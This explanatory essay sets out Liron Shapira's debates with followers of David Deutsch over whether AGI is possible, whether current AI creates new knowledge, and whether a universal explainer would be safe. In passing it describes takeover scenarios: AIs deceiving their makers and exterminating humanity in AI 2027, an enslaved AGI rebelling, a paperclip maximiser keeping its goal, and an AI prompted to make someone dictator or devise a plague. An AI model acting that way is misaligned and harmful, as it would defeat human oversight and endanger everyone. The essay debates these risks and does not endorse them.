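# Liron Shapira's critique of David Deutsch's views on AGI and creativity

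## What does David Deutsch say about AGI, and why does it matter for AI risk?

David Deutsch is a British physicist at the University of Oxford who founded the theory of quantum computation, the study of computers that use quantum effects. According to the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, he now works especially on constructor theory, an attempt to restate physics in terms of which processes are possible and which are not. He has also written two books for general readers. *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) combines quantum theory, computation, evolution and the theory of knowledge into a single account, and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that knowledge can grow without limit. Both follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by guesses and refutations, a view called critical rationalism. Deutsch adds what he calls a footnote to Popper,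 that the purpose of guessing and refuting is to find explanations.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine able to do any intellectual work a human can. Deutsch uses the term more strictly, for a program that creates explanations as people do, and he considers any such program a person. People who expect an AI catastrophe usually argue that developers will build a mind far beyond human understanding, with goals nobody chose, and then fail to control it. Deutsch rejects this argument. In *The Deutsch Files I*, he told the investor Naval Ravikant that he cannot take seriously any threat to civilisation from outside, and he listed AIs and AGIs with dictators and terrorists. He thinks only civilisation's own mistakes could end it.

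Deutsch's reasons form a chain of six steps, spread over essays and interviews since 2012. The reassurance about AI risk comes from what he builds on the claim that AGI is possible, not from the claim itself.

### 1. Computers are universal, so AGI is possible

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. An ordinary laptop falls just short of being one because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. In the 1980s Deutsch tied this idea to physics. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, he told the psychologist that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform, and that Turing's older universal machine can compute the same classical functions, though it may take far longer. Since a brain is a physical object, some program must exist that does what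 a brain does.

Deutsch drew this conclusion in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. In a newspaper version on the Oxford Martin School's website, he also wrote that the field had "made no progress whatever" in six decades. The two claims are consistent, because knowing that a program exists doesn't help anyone find it. Pinker pressed this point, and Deutsch agreed that a universal machine doesn't come with the knowledge of what to run. People who fear AGI have to accept Deutsch's conclusion that it is possible, since their fear also assumes that someone can build it.

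### 2. No mind can understand what people in principle cannot

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, minds that can in principle create and understand any explanation that anyone could understand. In *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the hardware of minds differs only in speed and memory, and that people can add both with the same technology an AGI would use. As for software, he argued that an opponent has to claim there are concepts humans can never grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees believes this, reasoning that since apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics, aliens may grasp something that humans never could. Deutsch replies that any special organ the aliens had would still be a computer, and engineers could in principle attach an equivalent to a human brain.

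He also has a more philosophical argument. In *David Deutsch*, a 2023 interview with Naval, he said that postulating a limit beyond which explanation stops is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural. He compared it to predicting that the world will end on a particular Tuesday, a detailed prediction with no explanation behind it, and he put an "AGI apocalypse" in the same class. If he is right, no superintelligence can be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants.

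Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to explaining. Turing universality shows that a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any program by hand. But carrying out a program is not the same as understanding it, and Deutsch relies on this distinction when he compares ChatGPT's arithmetic to that of students who pass tests by practice without ever learning what multiplication is. The universality of explanation therefore needs its own argument, and Deutsch's is that nobody has a good account of where the limit on what people can explain would lie.

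More than a fifth of American adults in a national literacy survey could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and Patel tested the claim by asking whether such people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they could have in principle. He said they are held back by software, meaning culture and interest, which can change. Patel countered that identical twins raised apart have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that the difference lies in hardware. Deutsch replied that no twin study controls for everything, and that adults may treat children who look or act alike in similar ways without noticing. His explanation is possible, but if many people never exercise an ability in their lifetime, the fact that they have it is little help in predicting who would win a conflict with a fast machine.

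Deutsch grants that speed matters. In a later interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he said that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will think ten times as much, but that humans can use the same fast computers and experiments take as long as they take. Because experiments take time, he told Pinker that the "runaway" part of the doom story is among the least plausible, since a machine would have to do science to get better hardware. His argument is reassuring only if people get the upgrades in time, which universality does not guarantee.

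### 3. Nobody yet knows how to program creativity

Deutsch told the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler in 2021 that by creativity he means the human kind, which creates new explanations by conjecture and criticism. Biological evolution also creates knowledge, but none of it is explanatory, and evolution is limited in what it can reach because every intermediate organism has to survive. An engineer can propose a new tailplane and then reject it without building the intermediate aircraft that would crash. This is why, Deutsch told Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files III*, people can devise a system for deflecting asteroids and evolution cannot be expected to. He also denies that creativity is just the mixing of old ideas, because then the skyscraper would have contained nothing new since our ancestors were banging rocks together.

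*Creative blocks* argues that programmers can't write a program for creativity because nobody can specify it the way they specify everything else a program does. Deutsch went further with Ravikant, saying that creativity is impossible to define because a definition would set up a formal system, and a machine built to fit the definition could never go beyond that system. His example was Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He said a machine given only the axioms could never produce the theorem. The example is weaker than it sounds, since logicians have long been able to write out Gödel's proof inside ordinary formal systems, though Deutsch can still say that nobody discovered the proof by mechanically working through axioms.

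Deutsch therefore expects AGI to come from an idea, not from scale. He told Ravikant that if he knew how, he could write the program on the computer he already owns, which makes him wary of rules that restrict large amounts of computing power. When Sana's interviewers asked what a sign of AGI would look like, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not something in the machine. He told Pinker that until we have that explanation, research on AGI safety resembles research on starship safety.

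This is reassurance about timing, and it works only if nobody can build a creative program without first understanding creativity. Deutsch's own views leave open the possibility that someone could. Evolution produced human creativity with no theory. He told Patel that a simulation of human evolution would be the greatest crime in history, because of the suffering of the people who emerged along the way, and that worry makes sense only if the method might work. His best defence, in *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), is that simulated organisms always improve for a while and then stop, whereas real evolution keeps going. But that is true only of the simulations people have run so far, and a better one could keep going too.

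### 4. Nobody can predict what a creative mind will think

Deutsch told Cowen that a book on dog behaviour might list in chapter 37 what a dog will do in each situation. He said the same chapter in a book on human behaviour would be blank, because people act on explanations and keep inventing new ones.

With Pinker, Deutsch used an example from the history of energy. If people in 1900 had been asked how to generate unlimited electricity by 2000, none would have named uranium. A machine built to be unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power, and its builders could not have known what they had ruled out.

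Deutsch uses the unpredictability of an AGI's thoughts to argue against prophecies of doom and against putting a probability on them. But the same unpredictability means that nobody can foresee that those thoughts will be harmless. Deutsch also makes some forecasts himself. He told Sana's interviewers that he could not foretell humanity one year ahead, but that in a million years people will either have spread through the galaxy or almost certainly be extinct. To dismiss the case for catastrophe because an AGI's thoughts are unpredictable, he would have to show that the case depends on the details of those thoughts, and not on some broad regularity like the one behind his own forecast.

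### 5. An AGI would be a person, and forced obedience would be slavery

Deutsch thinks there is only one kind of person, which includes men, women, children and any future AGI. He told Pinker that a brain does nothing but compute, so a program with the same generality will have feelings and an inner life too. Pinker was unconvinced and thought a perfect simulation might not be conscious. Deutsch called that dualism, the belief that mind is something beyond the physical process.

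Deutsch takes the legal consequences of treating AGIs as people literally. The first thing an AGI would own is the computer it runs on. If it wanted to copy itself, somebody would have to buy a second computer, which is one reason he doesn't expect a sudden explosion of copied minds. He also thinks the rule of one person, one vote would need some adjustment.

For AI risk, Deutsch's most important claim is about control: "If we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient," he told Pinker. Pinker objected, following Hume, that goals are separate from intelligence. (This is closely related to what writers on AI risk call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) Pinker argued that a machine could have limits on its goals, as a thermostat does, even if it had no limits on what it could know. Deutsch answered that a thermostat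 is not creative. He said that a creative system needs values it can change because it has to choose between conflicting aims, and that with fixed values it would sooner or later get stuck.

Deutsch told Cowen that developers might instead install code that extinguishes certain thoughts, such as how many paper clips the machine could make today. This would make the AGI less creative, he said, but its remaining creativity would be as dangerous as before, and it would now have a moral justification for rebelling. He told Pinker that such a slave revolt is the most plausible route to an AGI catastrophe. His remedy is to bring AGIs up as members of society, under laws (including laws on education) that people would have to amend first. He estimates that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. His chapter *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), in the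 anthology *Possible Minds*, takes a similar view. The book's introduction to the chapter describes a plea to leave AGI "free to conjecture" and adds that several other contributors would think this dangerous.

So the reassurance depends on people treating the AGI well. It also depends on two premises. One is that a mind can't be creative about how to achieve its goals unless it is free to choose them, which Pinker disputed. The other is that a good upbringing would work on a mind with no human ancestry, and experience with raising children can't settle that.

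### 6. Present AI is a different kind of thing

Deutsch finds current AI useful. He told Ravikant that he used ChatGPT many times a day, and told Sana's interviewers that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast. But he also said that ChatGPT "never was intelligent". He had asked it to draw Socrates with a young Plato built like a wrestler. It drew Plato bare-chested, and kept doing so when he told it to add clothes. Even the worst human artist, Deutsch said, understands a request to change this to that. He thinks language models are going in a great direction, but one almost opposite to the direction that leads to AGI.

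Deutsch explained the difference between AI and AGI to Patel in economic terms. He said an AGI could have had the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, but no AI could. If a trading program earns a fortune, he credits the value to its inventor's idea of where to search. On this view, AI safety is ordinary engineering, like deciding how much safer than human drivers a driverless car must be. That would be comforting if only persons could be dangerous, but this is a separate claim that doesn't follow from Deutsch's account of creativity.

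He has also named results that would count against him. In the first of the *Deutsch Files* he said of such models that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong", and predicted that they would not. Later, on September 24, 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked about a future GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch accepted this as a sign of AGI. The Decoder quotes his reasoning that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". The quantum gravity test is more demanding than the Riemann test, which a proof alone would meet, because it also requires an account of why the machine picked the problem.

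### Liron Shapira and the debates

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur and a long-time reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Since 2024 he has hosted the podcast Doom Debates, whose guests have included Yudkowsky and the AI critic Gary Marcus. In July 2024 Shapira described his position as similar to Yudkowsky's, with a P(doom), or probability of AI catastrophe, of around 50%. At the LessOnline conference in June 2026 he defended three claims against anyone who wanted to challenge them: godlike AI is coming soon, nobody will align the first such systems with human interests, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. Shapira admires Deutsch's other work but thinks he is badly wrong about AGI. He calls people who argue from Deutsch's philosophy "Deutschians".

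Three of them have debated him. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani host the podcast Increments and argue from Popper as much as from Deutsch. Brett Hall has spent years explaining Deutsch's books, and conducted the *Deutsch Files* interviews together with Ravikant. The main exchanges so far are these:

- **From November 2024:** two debates with Chugg and Masrani.
- **Autumn 2025:** a debate with Hall, which Shapira himself called a proxy for one between the principals.
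- **May 2026:** a public challenge from Shapira to Deutsch to debate him directly.

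## Does today's AI create new knowledge, and does the danger depend on it?

When Brett Hall debated Shapira in autumn 2025, they argued over whether today's AI creates new knowledge. Shapira recalled in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, a livestream of May 22, 2026, that Hall flatly said it does not. By new knowledge, Deutsch's followers mean the product of creativity in his sense, not a rearrangement of what a mind has read. According to Shapira's summary in *AI Took His Job, But He's Trying to Stay Optimistic*, another 2026 episode of his podcast, they believe that a model's output may equal a brilliant person's but is no evidence of intelligence, because the machine only predicts what a human would do. This is an opponent's summary, though it resembles Deutsch's own comparison of ChatGPT with students who pass tests by practice.

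Some readers have stopped fearing AI catastrophe because of Deutsch's philosophy. The post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by someone who believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat. Deutsch's work persuaded the writer that the usual safety argument gets the philosophy of knowledge, prediction and personhood wrong, and that computer chips and scaling are irrelevant.

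Shapira argues that how a machine works inside doesn't affect who ends up in control. He also argues that AI does create new knowledge, and did so publicly in 2026. Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

### Measuring work without opening the engine

Shapira explained to Asian Dad Energy, a YouTuber and software developer, why he ignores the mechanism. The YouTuber hadn't read Deutsch but argued much as Hall does. He called a language model "a simulation or a parroting of intelligence" and described it as a huge mathematical function that predicts the next word and works on different principles from reasoning.

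Shapira replied with a comparison to engines. Physicists define work as force times distance, without reference to pistons or steam. If an engine pushes a boulder across a room that has no other source of energy, an onlooker can tell that the engine is doing work. If it keeps pushing for an hour, the onlooker can also tell that it converts energy fairly efficiently. Someone who insisted on finding gears would miss that light, sound and chemical reactions can also do work. Shapira calls the equivalent study of intelligence intellidynamics, by analogy with thermodynamics. He has used the name since at least October 2025, when Doom Debates' *Robert Wright Interrogates the Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Doom Position* (2025) listed it among the topics, and he says others call the same field agent foundations.

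Outcome steering plays the role in intellidynamics that work plays in thermodynamics. Winning at chess is a narrow outcome among the enormous number of positions a board can reach, so a program that keeps winning whatever its opponent does is steering the game, and we can see this without reading its code. Shapira applies the same measure to jobs. A seasoned chief executive steers a company better than a random high-school student would, and Shapira thinks that within a few years an AI will do better than a person in virtually any job.

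Asian Dad Energy said at first that this sounded like being asked to believe in magic, but he then agreed that people have to respect AI's output on its merits, as they do a calculator's. Shapira then described a contest between a software company of 100 people and an AI brought back from 2126 to run in a 2026 data centre. Asian Dad Energy thought the AI would win "hands down" in any known line of business. He still favoured the humans where a company depended on something truly new, citing Steve Jobs and the personal computer.

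Shapira is right that how the winner works will be no comfort to whoever loses such a contest, but knowing how it works can help someone forecast who will lose. A chess program plays chess superbly and does nothing else, and a person who knows how it works can say so without trying it on other tasks. Deutsch's claim about creativity is a similar forecast, that the machine will stall wherever existing explanations run out. Thermodynamics can set limits without examining an engine's mechanism because it has general laws, such as the one that caps any heat engine's efficiency based on the temperatures it runs between. Intellidynamics, as Shapira presents it, has a measure but no comparable law. To find out whether AI stalls where Deutsch expects, one has to look at what it has done at the edge of human knowledge.

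### The Erdős problem and the question to Deutsch

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among *n* points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2*n*.

A finer grid gives more pairs at distance one. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point well inside the grid has twelve others at distance one. Four are five steps away along its row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². Since each pair contains two points, this makes nearly 6*n* pairs. Even finer grids, chosen so that more combinations of steps give distance one, can raise the total above any fixed multiple of *n*, but the number of pairs per point grows slowly. For large *n*, the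 total stays below *n* to the power 1.01, or to any other fixed power above 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than these grids. Disproving this meant finding arrangements of more and more points in which the number of pairs stays above the number of points raised to some fixed power greater than 1. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

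Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, advised his colleagues to sit down before reading the news. He called the question "a major open problem" that many mathematicians had tried. Shapira tagged Deutsch on Twitter and invited him to play a game called "Is It New Knowledge?" Then, during his May 22 livestream, Shapira opened Gowers's post and saw that Deutsch had commented "Amazing." Deutsch had not replied to Shapira, who said he wanted "a pound of flesh". Another user had asked Deutsch whether the result changed his philosophical view of AI models.

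One word is weak evidence of what Deutsch thought. He uses ChatGPT many times a day and still denies that it is intelligent, so he could find a proof amazing without counting it as new knowledge in his sense. He could also have been starting to change his mind.

Shapira admitted that he didn't yet follow the mathematics. OpenAI's page pictured the older, grid-like construction, and he couldn't see why its lines crossed over points he took to be one unit apart. A moment later he guessed correctly that the points are closer together than that. A week later, in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*, Shapira (2026) returned to the problem and to how the AI had beaten Erdős's grid.

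The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether the result came from a language model alone or from one combined with symbolic tools such as Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. The answer would help in forecasting which kind of system will improve fastest, but it doesn't affect whether the result was new.

### A patent against a proof

Shapira used the disproof in his argument with Asian Dad Energy, who held that an AI's innovations can be very valuable but are always derivative, and that only people produce genuine ones. Shapira asked when he had last produced a genuine innovation himself. Asian Dad Energy said he had done so twice in his life. After a round of layoffs, his employer had made him reapply for his former title, and the application required a few patents. He filed several on software algorithms, and two succeeded.

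Shapira then asked whether a neutral reviewer ten years ago, given the patent application and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture with the names removed, would pick out the patent as the real innovation. "No, I don't think so at all," Asian Dad Energy answered. He added that outsiders, and probably even the inventor, find it very hard to tell a genuine innovation from a derivative one.

He conceded a lot there. The two kinds of innovation may still differ in how minds produce them, but if nobody can see the difference in the finished work, nobody can use it to predict which work AI will fail to produce. Anyone who wants to make forecasts with the distinction has to name a result that only genuine creativity could deliver, as Deutsch, to his credit, has done.

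Asian Dad Energy next argued that a model's training data limits what it can invent, even if humanity has missed some of the things within that limit. Shapira answered that all reasoning starts from something bounded. Logic has a finite set of inference rules, and people reach new results by chaining permitted steps. He said that finding a proof in mathematics is a search problem. A computer with unlimited time could list every possible chain of steps and check each one. In practice, the number of chains grows exponentially with their length, so the skill is in finding the promising ones early.

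Asian Dad Energy replied that the rules of physical reality are infinite and that human minds reduce them to a workable model of the world. He said a language model's operations have no connection with the world. Shapira said he had given an AI a photograph of his house, asked what a certain device was doing there, and received useful hypotheses.

Shapira's point about chains of inference is sound for mathematics, where the rules are fixed in advance, but much less convincing for physics. No list of permitted steps leads from Newton's equations and the astronomers' measurements to Einstein's curved spacetime, because somebody first had to think of describing gravity that way. Popper's followers have always made this argument against the view that theories come from data. The photograph example is not a rebuttal, because the model already had plenty of descriptions of household devices. A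 machine could therefore be the best mathematician in the world and still be unable to do what Einstein did. Whether that is true of present AI is an open question that the definition of inference can't settle.

### Is a proof an explanation?

A defender of Deutsch can say that a proof is not an explanation. A reader can check every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true, and Deutsch says that only people create explanations.

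Yet Deutsch said that a proof of the Riemann conjecture would refute him, and he didn't require the proof to be illuminating. The reply also fits the Erdős result badly. Disproving that conjecture requires showing how so many pairs of points can be the same distance apart, and a reader who follows the construction learns how. OpenAI also published an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Shapira's producer, who had scanned it, described about 150 pages in which the model considers one theory after another as an approach to the problem. The record reads like conjecture and criticism, which is how Deutsch defines creativity. It may be a poor guide to what went on inside the model, but a critic who dismisses it for that reason needs some evidence about what did go on there, beyond the fact that the model consists of matrices.

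### Who chose the problem?

Another reply is that a person chose the problem. Erdős posed it, and mathematicians stayed interested in it for 80 years before OpenAI's model solved it.

Deutsch had committed himself to something like this reply before the Erdős result, in an exchange with Sam Altman in September 2025. Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you* reports that Mathias Döpfner, the publisher, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by putting Deutsch on live from Oxford.

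Altman imagined a GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so, which problems it had been considering and why it chose that one, as quoted by Windows Central. Its output would still look like a language model's. Altman asked Deutsch whether this would persuade him, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear.

The Erdős result comes closest to showing the "how", because of those 150 pages. It doesn't show the "why", because a person posed the question. The "why" matters to Deutsch because he thinks we recognise people as general intelligences "by telling their story", as The Decoder quotes him, and a person's story is mostly about what they chose to care about.

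A weakness of the test is that a language model has been trained on thousands of scientists' accounts of why they took up a problem, so it could write another whether or not that account was true. Altman's wording doesn't specify how anyone would check.

In mathematics, anyone who knows the field can also find a bad step by checking a proof line by line, but no such procedure shows that a research idea is stale. The Erdős result is therefore weaker evidence about subjects where a model would have to criticise its own ideas.

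The claim that people choose the problems holds up much better against the Erdős result than the claim that a proof explains nothing. But it is also narrower than Hall's claim that AI creates no new knowledge, and it is hard to describe the Erdős construction as anything other than new knowledge.

### Danger without new knowledge

Asian Dad Energy made his own version of the argument about who chooses, concluding that the initiative always has to come from a human. He argued that a language model does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, whereas a person in a sensory-deprivation tank keeps thinking.

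Shapira accepted this for the sake of argument. He said that sooner or later somebody will give a superintelligent AI a prompt such as "Make me the dictator". One prompt is enough, because a program can keep feeding the model's output back to it. The open question is whether that loop steers outcomes better than people do.

When Shapira asked for his P(doom), Asian Dad Energy put it above 50%, at least as high as Shapira's own. He still believed that AI cannot truly innovate. In his scenario, the leaders of a country fear they are about to lose power and ask their most advanced AI for a way to get rid of their rivals permanently. The AI finds a method that its training data already makes possible, perhaps a plague, and the method kills everyone. Shapira said this was close to the scenario he considers most likely, but they disagreed about whether the AI would want anything.

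One man's estimate is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but his position is consistent, so "AI is not dangerous" does not follow from "AI creates no new knowledge" alone. The conclusion also requires the premise that a machine could seize power or kill on a large scale only with explanations nobody yet has. For much of what people fear, this premise looks false. Computer viruses, fraud and disease are already well understood, and a machine could do a great deal of harm by applying existing knowledge faster and more persistently than any human group.

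A Deutschian can still argue that novelty favours the defenders. If only people can create something truly new, they may find a vaccine or a countermeasure that the machine could not have predicted. That hope is reasonable when an attack is slow enough to give them time to think. It became weaker in May 2026, when a machine found a construction that mathematicians had missed for 80 years, after people had told it what to look for.

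## Would an AGI that can explain anything be safe?

An AGI in Deutsch's sense is a universal explainer. His followers find the prospect of one reassuring because they expect it to work out right and wrong the same way it works out physics. Shapira thinks it could understand both well and still kill everyone.

### Morality as something a mind can discover

Deutsch holds that some answers to moral questions are better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them. He thinks people find the better answers the way scientists find better theories, by guessing and then looking for mistakes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he even says that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. On this view, a mind that can correct its errors about planets can also correct its errors about what to want.

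The reader whom Deutsch persuaded to stop worrying about AI after a decade argues that a superintelligence that really surpasses people intellectually should surpass them morally too, because Enlightenment ideas about equality and liberty followed from better explanations than the ones before them. The reader finds the idea of a machine that masters physics but can't grasp why murder is wrong incoherent. The reader also expects a superintelligence to know that it makes mistakes and to want other problem solvers around to catch them.

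Many of the writer's examples come from Brett Hall's long video critique of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, deceive their makers and wipe out humanity. Shapira made an episode about the scenario in April 2025 and, according to Metacast's *Doom Debates*, called it highly plausible. He has also listed 83 "stops" on his "Doom Train", points at which a person might reject the argument for catastrophe, including "Intelligence yields moral goodness".

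The Deutschian case is weakest where it assumes that knowing what is right leads to doing it. Thomas Jefferson understood the case against slavery well enough to write that all men are created equal and to condemn slavery, yet he owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. A Deutschian can reply that other people kept criticising slavery until the country abolished it, and that this is how error correction is supposed to work. But abolition came 89 years after the Declaration of Independence, too late for several generations of slaves. And if an AGI's error is to exterminate humanity, no humans will be left to correct it.

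An AGI could reject a bad plan by thinking it through, as Deutsch's engineer rejects a tailplane design without crashing an aircraft. But to reject a plan on moral grounds, it would have to look for moral mistakes and care about the ones it found.

### Could a brilliant mind keep a senseless goal?

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. It has critics well outside Deutsch's circle. According to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Shapira counts among his biggest intellectual influences, rejects it.

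Shapira defends the thesis with an idea he calls goal-completeness, an analogy to the universal computers that Deutsch bases his own case on. Just as a universal computer can run any program, a goal-complete AI could take any goal as input and find actions that achieve it. Shapira says this may be his only original contribution to AI safety research.

He tested the idea in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, an episode dated May 7, 2026 on Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* page. Lumpenspace is the online name of a writer who studied mathematics and linguistics, worked in finance and wants more intelligence in the world as soon as possible. He isn't a follower of Deutsch, but his argument against orthogonality resembles the one Deutsch made to Pinker.

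Shapira and Lumpenspace argued over an old example of Yudkowsky's, an AI that fills the universe with tiny paperclips. Lumpenspace said that this won't happen because "it's boring". Shapira asked him to imagine a program that can plot a strategy for anything, and a programmer who tells it to pursue paperclips. He asked at what point, after 20 years, the program would stop because it had had enough, given that nobody had programmed boredom into it.

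Lumpenspace answered that nobody will ever have such a program. He thought Shapira was imagining something "godlike in terms of means and insect-like in terms of ends". He argued that a machine has to model people to beat them, and that among animals, goals become more varied and changeable as minds become more complex. Around the level of primates, or perhaps crows, he said, animals begin to examine and revise their own goals.

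Shapira gave the examples of people who devote themselves to running fast and of Jiro Ono, the chef in the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, who seems very intelligent and wants to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace replied that nobody can imagine John von Neumann setting out to be the world's best at sudoku. Shapira granted that talent and interesting goals are somewhat correlated, but objected that Lumpenspace was relying on this correlation for a great deal of safety. He is right, because a correlation among humans allows exceptions, and humans all share a recent ancestry that an AI would lack.

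By this stage Lumpenspace and Shapira were using the word "intelligence" for different things. Lumpenspace thinks the whole point of intelligence is to choose between goals, so to him a machine that never questions its goal isn't very intelligent. Shapira calls anything intelligent if it reliably gets the outcome it aims at. A Deutschian who sides with Lumpenspace can say that the paperclip machine isn't an AGI because it isn't a person. But that only reclassifies the machine, and if someone can build it and it works, the argument about moral discovery gives no reason to think people would be safe from it.

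Shapira thinks developers are already building something like this. In a February 2026 debate with the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who puts the risk of doom at 2.6%, Shapira described future AIs as "goal engines" inside friendly personalities, like nuclear cores in a wrapper. Adelstein expected them to stay compliant because training has worked well on current models. According to Play Podcasts, the two also argued about whether anyone could separate the engine from the personality. If someone can, the personality's willingness to reconsider its values matters little.

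Lumpenspace also argued that even if someone built a machine that only wanted copies of itself, machines that wanted intelligence would outcompete it. Shapira replied that the copier would want intelligence too, as a means to making copies. It would post clever sentinels on its borders and run a research department to study its rivals, while still making dumb copies in the middle of its territory. He thinks a goal like this is stable under self-improvement. A system that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will judge wanting something else to be a mistake.

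Lumpenspace replied that self-improvement changes whoever does it, and that evolution has always turned means into ends. Humans have sex for pleasure and use contraception, although sex evolved for reproduction. This is a real example of goals drifting away from the process that produced them, but it doesn't help the Deutschian case much. An AI trained to value human life could also drift away from that goal, whether or not its developers approved.

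The best point on Lumpenspace's side is that people have many half-consistent aims rather than a single standard, and a good argument can appeal to some of these aims to change others. Deutsch thinks any creative mind must be like this. Whether a powerful AI would be depends on how developers build it, and there isn't much evidence yet. In February 2025 Shapira devoted an episode to a Center for AI Safety paper. According to the show notes on Metacast, the paper found that models such as GPT-4 have "coherent utility functions", meaning they rank outcomes consistently enough for one scoring rule to describe their choices. A consistent ranking could still change under argument, and those models are now old.

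### Revised towards what?

Even if Lumpenspace is right that a superintelligence would keep revising its goals, it might not be safe for humans. He puts the chance that no biological humans will exist within about two generations at close to 30%. He prefers to say that AI will "supersede" people, and he is fine with that. When Shapira suggested that he must think intelligence bends towards morality, he repeatedly said no. He doesn't know what morality a superintelligence will have, and he expects only that its world won't be boring, though it might look horrible to us.

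Lumpenspace therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis but still thinks humanity might disappear. An AGI's ability to change its goals implies nothing about how humans will fare unless something steers those changes toward human welfare.

Lumpenspace defended his calm by saying that a modern city would have terrified an australopithecine, and that he is glad none of them managed to align us with their values. Shapira is open to this up to a point, since he calls himself a transhumanist and could accept digital descendants as worthy successors. But he distinguishes values that bend from values that snap. He guessed that at least 20% of all humans who ever lived, given a full description of modern life, would dislike parts of it and still conclude that their descendants had done well. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified. Neither had any data, and it's hard to see how anyone could get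 it.

A Deutschian can make a stronger case than Lumpenspace by appealing to objective morality. If there are moral truths and an AGI keeps correcting its mistakes, its values should move towards them. Lumpenspace's view gives no such reason to expect an AGI's values to improve.

A Deutschian can also answer Shapira's comparison with mice. Shapira said that a mouse able to reason a little could predict that mice would lose land when humans moved in, whatever else the humans wanted. But mice aren't persons, and in Deutsch's view people and AGIs are the same kind of thing, so an AGI that got morality right would recognise people as its equals.

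This is the strongest form of the reassurance, but it depends on the moral truth being favorable to humans. An objective truth is one that everybody can be wrong about. If people have been wrong about slavery and much else, they may also be wrong about how much of the world's land and energy they are entitled to keep. An AGI might conclude, sincerely and even correctly, that a billion happy digital people have a better claim to a city's electricity than the city's residents do. It could understand why murder is wrong and still leave humans with very little.

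### Two universal minds can be badly matched

The debate with Lumpenspace also showed that Shapira accepts part of Deutsch's picture. Lumpenspace asked why anyone should expect to understand a superintelligence's aims if it will be to humans as humans are to rats. Shapira answered that there is a threshold between rats and people. He argued that a rat can't ask what the world will be like in 100 years, while humans can ask most questions worth asking.

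Lumpenspace called it "an incredible coincidence" that the threshold for reasoning should fall exactly at the human level. He added that if reasoning begins with humans, a superintelligence isn't so far above us. Shapira appealed to the theory of computation, in which quite simple machines become universal at a definite point. That doesn't fully answer the question, because he supports the step from universal computing to universal explaining no better than Deutsch does.

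He then said that people have trouble keeping in mind both that humans are universal and that a better thinker could still crush them like ants. He thinks Deutsch noticed the first fact, became enamoured of it, and concluded that no other threshold was interesting.

Chess shows how both can be true. A strong club player knows all the rules and, with enough time and a patient teacher, can understand why each of Magnus Carlsen's moves was good, but will still lose to him. Here, as in much of their disagreement, Deutsch is talking about what a mind could eventually understand, and Shapira is worried about what happens before then.

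### What speed adds

Deutsch accepts that minds can differ in speed and memory. An AGI with the same range of understanding as a human, but running 100 times faster, would do a century of human thinking in a year. If a person took five minutes to answer its question, it could do more than eight hours of thinking while it waited.

Experiments don't speed up with it. A cell culture that takes a month to grow will keep this mind waiting for what feels like eight years. Deutsch relies on this when he doubts that AI progress could run away, and simple arithmetic supports him in some cases. If thinking makes up a share *s* of the time a project takes, and the rest is waiting, then thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project faster by a factor of

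1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/100).

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, the project finishes only about twice as fast. At 90% it finishes about 9 times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. The advantage is therefore small in drug trials and very large in mathematics, programming or searching software for security holes.

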